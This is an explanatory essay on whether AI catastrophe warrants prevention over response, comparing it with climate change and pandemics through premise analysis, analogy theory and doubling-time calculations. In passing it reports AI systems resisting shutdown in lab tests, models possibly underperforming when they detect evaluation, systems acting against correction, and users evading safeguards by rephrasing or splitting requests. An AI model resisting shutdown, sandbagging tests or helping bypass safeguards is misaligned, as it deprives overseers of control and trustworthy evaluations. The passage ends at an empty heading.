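# Comparing AI catastrophe with climate change and pandemics: how to judge the case for prevention over response

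## Prevention, response and the three threats compared

Climate change, pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI) can each harm people in many countries at once, and people who want early action on AI often compare it with the other two. They point out that carbon dioxide built up in the air for decades while governments waited, and that Covid-19 crossed the world before most health services could respond. They argue that AI is developing quickly, so governments should act before it causes a catastrophe, by which they mean mass death, permanent loss of human control over AI systems, or human extinction. Some critics accept the danger but would rather spend on response and recovery. Others think the comparison fails because AI is too different from a gas or a virus.

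Behind the comparison lies a problem of timing. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science that drew on more than 100 experts, call it the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and policymakers who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. When the United Nations (2026) released the first findings of its own scientific panel on AI in July, it made the second half of the same point: governments that hold out for clear evidence may find that they have missed their chance to act. (The two bodies are not fully independent of each other. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other.)

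As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems can solve hard problems in mathematics, write working software and carry out long tasks as agents, which are programs that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), more than a billion people use conversational AI every week, and nobody yet has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems.

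### Prevention, response, resilience and preparedness

A house fire illustrates the difference between four terms that people in this debate tend to confuse. Prevention lowers the chance that a harmful event starts, for example by replacing old wiring. Response contains the event or limits the damage once it has started, as when the fire brigade puts water on the flames. Resilience is a society's capacity to absorb damage and recover from it. Similarly, a family with insurance and relatives nearby is more resilient than a family with neither. Preparedness is work done before an event to make the response faster or better, and it includes providing smoke alarms, hydrants and fire engines, and holding drills.

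Most of the confusion comes from preparedness, which is early action but not prevention. A town that buys a second fire engine has acted early, but it will have as many fires as before. So a legislator who hears "we must act now on AI" can't tell from that what to fund. It could mean limits on which systems companies may build, which would be prevention, or a trained emergency team and a stock of protective masks, which would be preparedness.

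The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) has standard definitions of disaster terms, some of which differ from those used here. UNDRR's *Preparedness* (2017) matches the use here and gives contingency plans, stockpiles and field exercises as examples. UNDRR's *Response* (2017) begins "directly before" a disaster, so it would include evacuating people ahead of a storm. UNDRR's *Resilience* is broader than absorbing and recovering from a hazard, because it also includes resisting and adapting to one. UNDRR's *Prevention* includes dams and vaccination.

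Whether a measure counts as prevention depends on which event one has in mind. A dam, for example, prevents a flood but not the rain that causes it. Isolating the first ten patients with a new virus is a response to an outbreak, but it may also prevent a pandemic. Comparing the three threats therefore requires a fixed starting point for each. The natural choices are the emission of a greenhouse gas, the first human infection, and the moment when an AI system begins to do serious damage or escapes human control. Closing a coal plant is then prevention, even though the planet has already warmed, because it stops future emissions. Safety tests before the release of an AI system are also prevention, while shutting down a system that has already escaped is response. The scheme fits slow social change badly, since a gradual loss of human influence has no such starting point.

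### Four meanings of "mitigation"

"Mitigation" is the word most likely to mislead someone who moves between the three subjects. In climate policy it means prevention. Disaster Risk Gateway's *(Climate Change) Mitigation* reproduces the definition from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science: human action to reduce emissions of greenhouse gases or to enlarge the "sinks", such as forests, that absorb them. Disaster planners mean something close to the opposite. UNDRR's *Mitigation* (2017) is the lessening of a hazardous event's adverse impacts, and UNDRR adds a note that climate policy uses the word differently. (Climate policy has its own term, "adaptation", for sea walls and other ways of living with the warming.)

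Epidemiologists use "mitigation" more narrowly still. In March 2020 researchers at Imperial College London modelled two strategies against Covid-19. "Suppression" aimed to reverse the growth of the epidemic, and "mitigation", the weaker response, aimed to slow it without necessarily stopping it. The best mitigation policy in the model combined isolation of cases at home, home quarantine and social distancing for people over 70. It cut peak demand on hospitals by two-thirds and halved deaths, but still left an estimated 250,000 people dead in Britain and intensive care units overwhelmed.

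Economists use "mitigation" most broadly, and may apply it to reducing either the probability of a hazard or the size of the loss. The expected loss is the product of the two. Suppose a house has a 1% chance of burning in a given year and the fire would cost $500,000. The expected loss is $5,000 a year. Better wiring that halves the chance of fire reduces it to $2,500, and so does a sprinkler that halves the damage. The two measures are roughly interchangeable for a house. They are not for human extinction, because the loss can't be partial and only its probability can be reduced.

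In its broad sense, "mitigation" covers both prevention and response, so readers can confuse the two. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, observes that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its economic output to mitigate a Covid-19 mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the catastrophic risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least that large, so Jones suggests that comparable spending on AI could be worthwhile. But the Covid-19 mitigation was a response. People cut their contacts after the virus had arrived, knowing that this would reduce infections. The AI mitigation in the model is prevention, spending that lowers the probability of extinction, and nobody has measured how far a given sum lowers it. Jones's equations include a separate term for the effectiveness of the spending, which is lost when people repeat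 only the 4% figure.

The *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published by the Center for AI Safety in 2023, is the best-known public appeal on the subject. Its signatories, who include the heads of the leading AI developers OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, call for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Mitigating a risk most naturally means preventing the disaster, but the wording could also cover better ways of stopping one already under way. The statement's examples don't include climate change, although the climate campaigner Bill McKibben also signed it.

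### How each threat does harm

Burning coal, oil and gas releases carbon dioxide, which lets sunlight in but absorbs part of the heat that the Earth sends back towards space. Oceans and plants take up some of the gas within years, but a substantial part stays in the air for centuries, and some for thousands of years. The temperature therefore depends mostly on the total that people have ever emitted. Halving the world's yearly emissions would slow the warming but not stop it. Warming roughly stops when net emissions reach zero, and the temperature then stays high for centuries. Almost every part of an economy contributes. The United Nations' *Climate Change Mitigation*, an entry in the organisation's subject thesaurus, lists energy, transport, buildings, industry, waste, agriculture and forestry. The Mitigation Action Facility, which funds climate projects, gives familiar remedies such as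 solar and wind power, better insulation and larger forests among its examples.

New human viruses mostly come from animals, and a laboratory accident can also start an outbreak. Covid-19 killed more than 7 million people worldwide, by the count Jones uses. A virus multiplies only inside living cells. An infected person sheds copies of it, for instance in breath, and some reach other people. If each case infects more than one other person on average, the outbreak grows, and if each infects fewer than one, it dies out. People can push that average below one by keeping apart, and vaccines, once developed, can do it with far less disruption. Unlike carbon dioxide, a virus leaves no stock that keeps doing harm for centuries after transmission stops.

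Writers usually describe three routes to AI catastrophe, one of which is misuse. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, argue that one determined person with AI could do what used to take a team of specialists, such as designing a new pathogen. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A catastrophe of this kind would be a pandemic, so the AI and pandemic threats overlap here, and a vaccine factory would be useful against both.

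Another route is loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues use to mean scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Developers train modern AI systems on data and examples rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and training can produce a system that works towards something other than what they intended. If it were capable enough, such a system might act to prevent people from correcting it. The United Nations panel notes that AI systems in laboratory settings have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. This is evidence that the behaviour occurs under conditions that experimenters arranged, but much weaker evidence that it would lead to catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues, drawing on research published before December 2025, judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control.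 That judgement is now a year old, and capabilities have improved quickly. The panel puts the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, at 19% in January 2025 and 88% in 2026.

People could also lose influence gradually, without any attack or escape, as companies and governments hand more decisions to AI. People would lose the skills and bargaining power that their work gave them, and control would become concentrated in a small group. Grey and Segerie class this as a systemic risk and stress that it can happen without any single AI system behaving badly.

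They also distinguish catastrophic harm, which affects about a tenth of the world's population or more but leaves room for recovery, from existential harm, which leaves none. They argue that existential risks call for prevention because nobody can learn from the failure afterwards. That is hard to dispute, but it leaves open whether people could stop such a disaster after it had begun.

### The three threats side by side

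| | Climate change | Pandemic | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cause** | Greenhouse gases build up in the air | A virus or other pathogen spreads from host to host | Misuse, loss of control, or gradual loss of human influence (disputed) |
| **Who produces the hazard** | Nearly everyone, some far more than others | Usually nobody on purpose; contact with animals, sometimes laboratory work | A few companies, mostly in the United States and China; for misuse, anyone with access |
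| **Who benefits from producing it** | Users and sellers of fossil fuel | Nobody from the disease itself; some people from farming, wildlife trade or research that raises the risk | Developers, investors, governments and over a billion users |
| **Speed** | Decades to centuries | Weeks to months | Anything from sudden to decades (disputed) |
| **Visibility before harm** | High: instruments track the gas and the warming | Low before the first cases, better once testing starts | Partial: tests exist, but their results may mislead (disputed) |
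| **Known remedy** | Yes: cut net emissions to zero | Partly: isolation and distancing at once, vaccines later | Partial safeguards; no reliable method of control (disputed) |

Two of the AI cells are fairly secure, those on who produces the hazard and who benefits from it. The United Nations panel reports that private firms made 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and that institutions in the United States produced 59 of that year's notable models, those in China 35 and those in the rest of the world 13. A government that wanted to reduce the hazard at its source would therefore have far fewer producers to deal with than in climate policy. The exception is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Other people can remove their safeguards, and the developer can do almost nothing about it. In who benefits, AI resembles climate change much more than a pandemic, because people want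 and pay for AI and fossil fuel, as they do not for a virus, and the danger is a by-product. Prevention may therefore take something of value away from somebody.

Researchers dispute the other four AI cells. They disagree about the cause, especially about loss of control. Even Jones, who favours heavy spending, calls the risk from a superintelligent system more speculative than the risk from "bad actors". Researchers also disagree about speed, because nobody knows whether AI will improve steadily or in a rapid burst.

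The visibility of AI's dangers is disputed for a reason that has no parallel in climate science. Measuring carbon dioxide in the air does not change how much is there, but the United Nations panel warns that an AI model may detect that it is being tested and may then score lower on dangerous abilities than it could. AI companies also design most of the safety tests for their own products, and government experts mainly see the results those companies choose to share.

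AI safeguards have improved, but Bengio and colleagues find that users can still sometimes obtain harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Some people conclude that developers should slow down until better methods exist, and others that society should build several layers of defence and expect some to fail.

An adviser, legislator, journalist or researcher who encounters the comparison in a speech or briefing can test it without settling all of this. They can start by writing out the argument's premises: that the expected harm is large, that waiting for visible harm would be too late or far costlier, that working measures exist, that they cost less than the harm they avert, and that someone can and will carry them out. A similarity between AI and a virus might support one of these premises but be irrelevant to the others. The next step is to consider how quickly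 each threat could develop, which determines whether a late response would have time to work, and then how good the evidence behind each warning is. It is worth estimating the value of early action, looking at what climate policy and pandemic preparedness achieved in practice, and deciding how to divide money and effort between prevention and response only after these steps.

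## Setting the argument out as premises

The argument "We waited too long on climate change and can't do the same with AI" is easy to agree with but hard to check. It combines a claim about climate policy, a claim about AI and an assumption that the two are alike in the relevant way. Writing these out as separate premises shows which ones the speaker supported and which the audience had to supply.

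### Bostrom and the limits of trial and error

Much of the case for acting before any harm is visible goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life from Earth or to permanently and drastically limit its potential. The paper's examples include engineered viruses and a superintelligent machine given the wrong goals.

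People learned to live with earthquakes, epidemics and car accidents by trial and error, because these happened many times and the survivors adjusted. Bostrom calls this approach "unworkable" for existential risks because people could not recover from the first error, and Grey and Segerie make the same point. People would have to foresee the danger and act to prevent it, which might require moral as well as economic sacrifices.

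Bostrom is surely right that humanity can't learn from its own extinction, but people who quote his argument tend to overestimate what it proves. People could still learn from a smaller accident with the same cause, as a family might replace its wiring after a small kitchen fire. To support action on AI now, the argument needs a further premise that AI would give no such warning, or that governments would have too little time to use it.

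The paper also fits badly with the comparisons to climate change and pandemics that advocates like to cite alongside it. Bostrom classes "moderate global warming" as a risk that humanity could endure, and lists influenza, smallpox and AIDS among the disasters that shaped people's habits of trial and error. The argument therefore depends on AI being different from an ordinary epidemic. Humanity survived Covid-19, so the pandemic is no evidence that AI allows no second chance. A speaker may well believe both that AI allows no second chance and that Covid-19 holds lessons for it, but the first belief needs separate support.

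Bostrom adds that a lower risk of extinction is a global public good. Everyone benefits, including those who contributed nothing, so markets may supply too little of it. This gives governments a reason to step in, but there is also reason to expect each one to rely on the others to do so.

### What public figures have said

In May 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, had just left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers. He told Reuters in an interview that climate change was a huge risk but that AI "might end up being more urgent" (*AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'*, 2023). He said people at least know the remedy for climate change, since if "you just stop burning carbon" things will eventually be okay, but for AI "it's not at all clear what you should do".

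The remark about climate is roughly correct, although "okay" overstates the outcome, because the planet would stay warm for centuries. Knowing the remedy is also not enough, since governments have known it for decades without fully applying it.

Hinton's advice on AI followed from his doubt about remedies. Daniel (2023) reports in *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat* that Hinton wanted development to continue, with "comparable resources" going into safety, and that he expected China to carry on if the United States stopped. At the time, he called a pause "utterly unrealistic", so his phrase "more urgent" was not a call for one.

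The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement later that month. The statement placed AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, so its signatories claimed only that these problems belong on the same list of priorities. The Elders, a group of former heads of state and other public figures, soon described it as identifying AI as a risk "comparable to" pandemics and nuclear war. This small change in wording implies that the risks are similar, so a reader might reasonably expect AI to behave like a pandemic.

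In October 2023, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that the world had taken too long to coordinate a response to climate change and was living with the consequences. "We can't afford the same delay with AI," he said, as quoted in Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis*. Bengio, Hinton and others made the same argument in a 2024 paper in *Science*, writing that the world took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and that decades could be too long for AI.

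Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) offer a more hopeful precedent in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, an article for TIME. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to run the international body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. In their opening summary, they write that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Robinson had earlier asked governments for binding rules that all countries agree on, in place of voluntary agreements between companies and a few states, in a statement for The Elders after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

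### One remark as five premises

Hassabis's remark is the best one to take apart, because he gives a reason as well as a ranking. Written out in full, the argument would go like this:

1. **Size.** The expected harm from AI catastrophe is large.
2. **Lateness.** If governments wait until AI does visible harm, their action will come too late or cost far more.
3. **Means.** Measures that would lower the chance of catastrophe exist now.
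4. **Price.** Those measures cost less than the harm they would avert.
5. **Politics.** Someone can carry them out, and will.
6. Therefore, governments and companies should take those measures now, before any visible harm.

Hassabis asserted the premise about size when he said that the world should take AI's risks as seriously as climate change. He was speaking of future systems, since he thought those of 2023 "aren't of risk" but the next few generations might be. He also asserted the premise about lateness, with climate change as his evidence. He said nothing about the means of prevention or its price. That is normal in an interview, but listeners will assume he means whatever measure they already favour, so a supporter of safety tests and a supporter of a worldwide ban may both agree with him.

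If governments took decades to coordinate on climate change, that may show that delay is harmful, but it also suggests that they will be slow again. This history therefore supports the second premise but undermines the fifth. An advocate who uses it needs to explain why governments would coordinate faster on AI, for instance because only a few companies produce the most capable systems.

The table compares the other remarks with the same premises. It covers only the words discussed above, and most of these people have said more elsewhere.

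| | Size | Lateness | Means | Price | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hinton, May 2023** | Asserts it | Suggests it: the danger is close enough to need work now | Doubts it | Asks for comparable spending on safety, without weighing cost against benefit | Doubts it for a pause |
| **Signatories of the Center for AI Safety statement** | Assert it | Leave it out | Leave it out | Leave it out | Leave it out |
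| **Hassabis, October 2023** | Asserts it | Asserts it | Leaves it out | Leaves it out | Cites a precedent that counts against it |
| **Bengio, Hinton and others, 2024 (the climate sentence)** | Leave it out | Assert it | Leave it out | Leave it out | Cite a precedent that counts against it |
| **Robinson and Üzümcü (opening summary)** | Assert it: the risk is "existential" | Leave it out | Point to earlier governance | Leave it out | Assert that it is possible |

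None of the papers argues for the premise about the cost of prevention. That premise is the most likely to divide people who agree about everything else, because a test that delays a product by a month and a ban on the product have very different costs.

If one premise fails, so does the conclusion, but there are still alternatives to doing nothing. Someone who accepts that the harm would be very large and that a response would come too late, but doubts that any measure works, has a good argument for research. That was roughly Hinton's position in 2023. Someone who doesn't accept that a response would come too late can still support preparing one.

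Two mistakes are easy to make even when the premises are written out. One is to switch preventive measures partway through, for example by citing safety tests to show that means exist and an international treaty to show that the benefit would be huge. The premises on means, price and politics have to concern the same measure. The other is to switch catastrophes, for example by using extinction to show how large the harm would be and a wave of fraud to show how likely it is.

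### When a similarity counts

Speakers rely on comparisons most often to support the premises about lateness and politics, so it helps to know what a comparison can prove. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) gives the general form of such an argument. When two things are alike in some known respects and one has a further feature, we infer that the other has that feature too, or something like it. The conclusion never follows with certainty, and nobody has found an acceptable general rule for telling good inferences from bad ones.

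Counting similarities is not enough to judge an analogy. In an example from the encyclopedia, "has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "has the same length as", said of lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to infer that lines of equal length do too, because the shared logic has nothing to do with why swans gather.

Courts have to make the same judgement about relevance. In 1932 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held a manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer, partly because the customer had no chance to inspect the contents. Another court extended the principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair made a lift collapse. But when a defective crane injured a workman, a court refused to extend it, because he had been able to examine the crane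 and knew about the defects. The chance to inspect decided these cases, rather than any physical resemblance to a bottle of ginger beer, because the lack of that chance was part of the reason for the manufacturer's duty.

The philosopher Paul Bartha sets two conditions for an argument by analogy. First, in the familiar case, the known similarities must be clearly connected to the further feature being inferred. Second, there must be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference to break it.

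Bartha's conditions require anyone arguing from climate change to explain why delay was harmful there. It was harmful largely because carbon dioxide accumulates, so every year of delay adds to the total. AI has no equivalent buildup, so the inference fails. An advocate can repair it by naming a process in AI with the same effect. For example, nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and governments may come to depend on AI systems that they would later like to restrict. But the advocate then needs evidence about AI, and climate change serves only as an illustration.

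Delay on climate change also had a political cause, because sellers and users of fossil fuel gained from carrying on, as developers and users of AI do now. This link between gain and delay therefore applies to AI much better. The physical difference between software and carbon dioxide doesn't matter here, though it would matter a lot to an argument about whether inspectors could find an illegal source.

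A comparison has less to prove when its conclusion is modest. The encyclopedia distinguishes showing that an idea is worth taking seriously from showing that it is probable. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have life, because they orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and several have moons. The later philosopher Susan Stebbing found this suggestive because Reid claimed so little. John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected it because people knew so little about the planets. Comparisons between AI and pandemics can be judged either way. They can be a good reason to investigate whether AI could cause a catastrophe faster than people can respond, but they can't establish how probable that is.

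### Ranking, illustrating and predicting

A comparison may rank a risk, illustrate a mechanism or predict how institutions will behave, and each use calls for different evidence.

The signatories of the 2023 statement were ranking risks, which requires a common scale, such as expected deaths, but doesn't require the harms to come about in similar ways. A critic who replies that AI does not spread like a virus has therefore not challenged the ranking, and would do better to question the estimates behind it. Those estimates depend on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk at the time, because a decision has to rest on the best estimate available when someone makes it.

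People who say that the world is now where it was with Covid-19 in February 2020 mean that something that keeps doubling can look small until shortly before it overwhelms everyone. Covid-19 shows that this can happen, but whether AI is growing in this way has to be measured.

Hassabis was predicting how institutions will behave. Robinson and Üzümcü make the same kind of prediction but draw the opposite lesson, and so does anyone who expects a scientific panel modelled on the climate one to work for AI make a prediction of this kind. Such predictions depend on the two cases having similar actors, incentives and historical circumstances. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which note that AI has produced no international consensus like the one that followed the bombing of Hiroshima. This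 difference weakens the nuclear precedent as support for prevention. Governments began serious talks on controlling the bomb after it had destroyed two cities, which is evidence that they can act after visible harm.

A speaker can easily slide from one use of the comparison to another. For example, once an audience accepts that AI ranks with pandemics, the speaker may assume that AI needs something like the World Health Organization, even though the ranking doesn't support that conclusion.

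### The complaint that the 2023 statement offers no remedy

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), a philosopher and two AI researchers, answered the one-sentence statement soon after it came out. They mainly object to how it ranks the risk. They argue that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and that other risks from AI, such as greater inequality and governments using AI to undermine freedom, are just as important and much more urgent. They also find the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" unclear about how the harm would happen. It suggests a machine acting on its own, but they think a "rogue human" with AI's help could do the same damage much sooner. They want more discussion of what to do and less of what to worry about.

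The Center for AI Safety had explained in a preamble that experts found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short statement would open up discussion and create common knowledge of how many shared the concern. This is a fair answer to the complaint about remedies, because people who disagree about what to do can all sign one sentence, and a detailed programme would probably have had fewer signatures. But it doesn't answer the complaint about priority. The signatories ranked the risk, and a ranking needs reasons even when it is meant to start a conversation.

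Lazar and colleagues also pose a dilemma. If the signatories believed that existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should have shut down their data centres. If they believed that the danger was "a way off" and depended on an unpredictable scientific advance, they should have given more weight to nearer risks. The dilemma leaves out the possibility that the danger is some years away but prevention takes years to build, which would make the work urgent now. AI systems have become far more capable since 2023, which makes "a way off" harder to defend.

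The three critics endorse the precautionary principle, the rule that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible harm. They want institutions that reduce today's harms and can deal with new ones as people learn more. They also suggest that people can collectively control the future of AI, perhaps more than they can control pandemics, nuclear war or climate change. If so, this difference strengthens the case for prevention.

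### Choosing the comparison to fit the policy

Matthijs Maas collected 55 comparisons for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, including a brain, an alien, a weapon, a product and the new electricity. Many of them imply a particular policy. For example, officials who think of AI as a product will turn to product-safety law, which may miss risks that arise while a company is still developing a system.

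Because so many comparisons are available, people can pick one that supports the conclusion they already want. Maas describes a copyright dispute in which the plaintiffs supported their case by calling AI image generators "collage tools" that store compressed copies of other people's pictures. Others replied that a generator is more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting, which would imply that training is fair use or falls outside copyright law.

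Such language seems to have a limited effect on people. In a 2011 study that Maas cites, participants who read about crime as a "beast" tended to recommend tougher law enforcement, while those who read about it as a "virus" put more emphasis on measures like those used in public health. But a majority of the "virus" group still favored law enforcement, though a smaller majority than in the "beast" group.

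Even a single comparison lets a speaker choose which part to cite. Hatz finds that "the nuclear analogy" covers the secret research of the early 1940s, Cold War deterrence, arms-control treaties and the safety rules for power stations. A speaker can therefore cite arms control to argue for a treaty, or the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to argue for a crash programme. A useful check is to replace the comparison with a rival one, such as electricity instead of carbon dioxide, and see whether the argument still supports the speaker's policy. If it doesn't, the speaker has probably not given enough evidence about AI itself.

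The reverse mistake is to reject a comparison because the two things differ. Critics of the nuclear analogy point out that AI has uses across the economy, that private companies lead its development and that software is hard to detect. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison can still supply concepts and warnings from past failures, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. One such failure is the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. According to one account in the review, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to cement American dominance. The lesson concerns rivalry between states, so it may well apply to AI.

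Controls on uranium carry over less well to AI. Some researchers would restrict advanced computer chips in the same way, because training a leading model takes large numbers of them. But chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and nuclear technology has no equivalent of a trained model that its developer releases for anyone to copy.

Every comparison is also limited because nobody can rerun history with different decisions to see what would have changed. Climate change and the early history of nuclear weapons are each a single case. Pandemics have happened repeatedly, and governments have responded to them in different ways, so predictions from pandemics at least draw on more than one case.

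## Comparing how fast each threat grows

The first half of the premise about lateness is that waiting does harm, and anyone who knows how a threat grows can roughly estimate how much. The estimates for an epidemic and for climate change are so different that a speaker who cites both is making two separate arguments about AI.

### A week's delay in an outbreak, a year's delay on carbon dioxide

Early in an outbreak, cases double at a fairly steady interval. With N0 cases at the start and a doubling time of d days, the number after t days is:

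N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/d)

In several European countries in March 2020, Covid-19 cases doubled about every three days. At that rate, 100 cases become roughly 500 in a week, since 2^(7/3) is about 5, and roughly 2,500 in two weeks. Suppose a lockdown then makes cases halve every ten days. The number of infections still to come is proportional to the number of cases on the lockdown's first day, so starting a week later makes it about five times as large. Estimates of the deaths caused by late lockdowns depend largely on this multiplication.

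The effect of a delay depends on its length relative to the doubling time. A week's delay would double the number of cases if they doubled every week, but add just over 1% if they doubled every year. The formula eventually stops working, because people start to avoid each other and the virus has fewer people left to infect.

Warming instead follows the running total of emissions. In its 2021 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated 0.45°C of warming for every trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. People now emit slightly more than 40 billion tonnes a year, or 0.04 trillion. If governments delay a programme of cuts by a year and keep emissions level in the meantime, they add 0.04 × 0.45 = 0.018°C, or about 0.02°C. That increase is too small for anyone to notice, but it lasts for centuries. The tenth year of delay adds as much as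 the first, so a decade of delay adds about 0.2°C.

Delay is a bigger problem than this if governments want to stay below a fixed temperature. Suppose that limit allows another 400 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Countries emitting 40 billion tonnes a year could stay within it by cutting emissions steadily to zero over 20 years. If they wait five years first, they use up 200 billion tonnes and have only ten years left to reach zero. Each tonne still adds about the same amount of warming, but countries have to cut emissions twice as fast.

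### How fast AI is improving

AI has doubling times too. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments and interpret the results, a skill that could speed up AI research itself. They gave 20 models, released between 2023 and 2026, eight problems of the kind that AI companies face, such as selecting training data. A separate coding agent ran all the experiments so that a model's programming skill would not affect its score. They also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits, including 40 hours of computing on a single chip. They compared each model with the best human attempt at each problem, so a model that needs 20 hours to reach a score that took the human 40 counts as twice as efficient.

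By this measure, the leading models' efficiency has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0 months), compared with every 14 months before that. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the human standard.

When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored computing time and compared only the quality of the final result, the same runs showed much slower growth, with a doubling every 14.6 months and no significant acceleration. So "AI is doubling every three months" is true of how quickly models reach a given result, but not of how good their best results are. The table shows how much the choice of measure matters.

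| Length of delay | Covid-19 cases (doubling every 3 days) | Warming from carbon dioxide | AI's experimental efficiency (doubling every 3.0 months) | Quality of AI's final results (doubling every 14.6 months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One week** | × 5 | + 0.0003°C | × 1.05 | × 1.01 |
| **Three months** | Formula no longer holds | + 0.005°C | × 2 | × 1.15 |
| **One year** | Formula no longer holds | + 0.02°C | × 16 | × 1.8 |

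Even the three-month figure may be too high for real research. The researchers deliberately used problems that were easy to score. When they hid the scoring method for four of them, the two models they tested lost about half their efficiency or more, although the drop was not statistically significant with so few problems. Both models lost a similar share, so there is no sign that messier work would change the doubling time. None of the 540 model submissions that the researchers had an AI model classify contained a structurally new idea, and neither did any of the human submissions.

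The other striking measurement concerns pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, when it learns to predict text. "Loss" measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen before. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the losses of OpenAI's models, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, analysed them. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, about seven times as fast.

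Loss has no doubling time because it falls towards a floor, since some text is impossible to predict. If loss falls seven times as fast, the model does not become seven times as capable. Loss also does not reflect a large part of what developers do. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good answers.

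The sudden break may also have a fairly ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then saw the gains from two years of research arrive together around March 2026. If so, the break reflects delayed progress, and the pace may drop again. This fits with *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, in which Mowshowitz (2026) observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Mowshowitz still expects the acceleration to continue. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR noted in December that two broader indexes of capability don't show the break, and suggested that models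 differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

The case for some acceleration doesn't depend on loss, though. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of capability in April and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. It attributed this acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a widely quoted measure, the "time horizon", as the length of task that a model completes with a given reliability, such as half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a human expert. In January METR (2026) wrote that in its original data the time horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. But it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. By November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues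 (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. Their newer tasks call for more judgement, and models did worse on them. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

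Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from such benchmarks with what OpenAI and Google report about their own research. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's real-world figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. The slower growth matters more than the gap, because if both figures rose at the same rate, the gap would only shift the dates.

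The growth of AI capability looks more like an outbreak's than like warming, because several measures of it have been doubling, over periods that range from about three months to more than a year. Even the fastest is about 30 times slower than Covid-19 was in March 2020. A week's delay was disastrous then but hardly matters for AI. Laws commonly take a year or two, however, and a delay that long might matter a great deal.

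### The pace of AI and the pace of law

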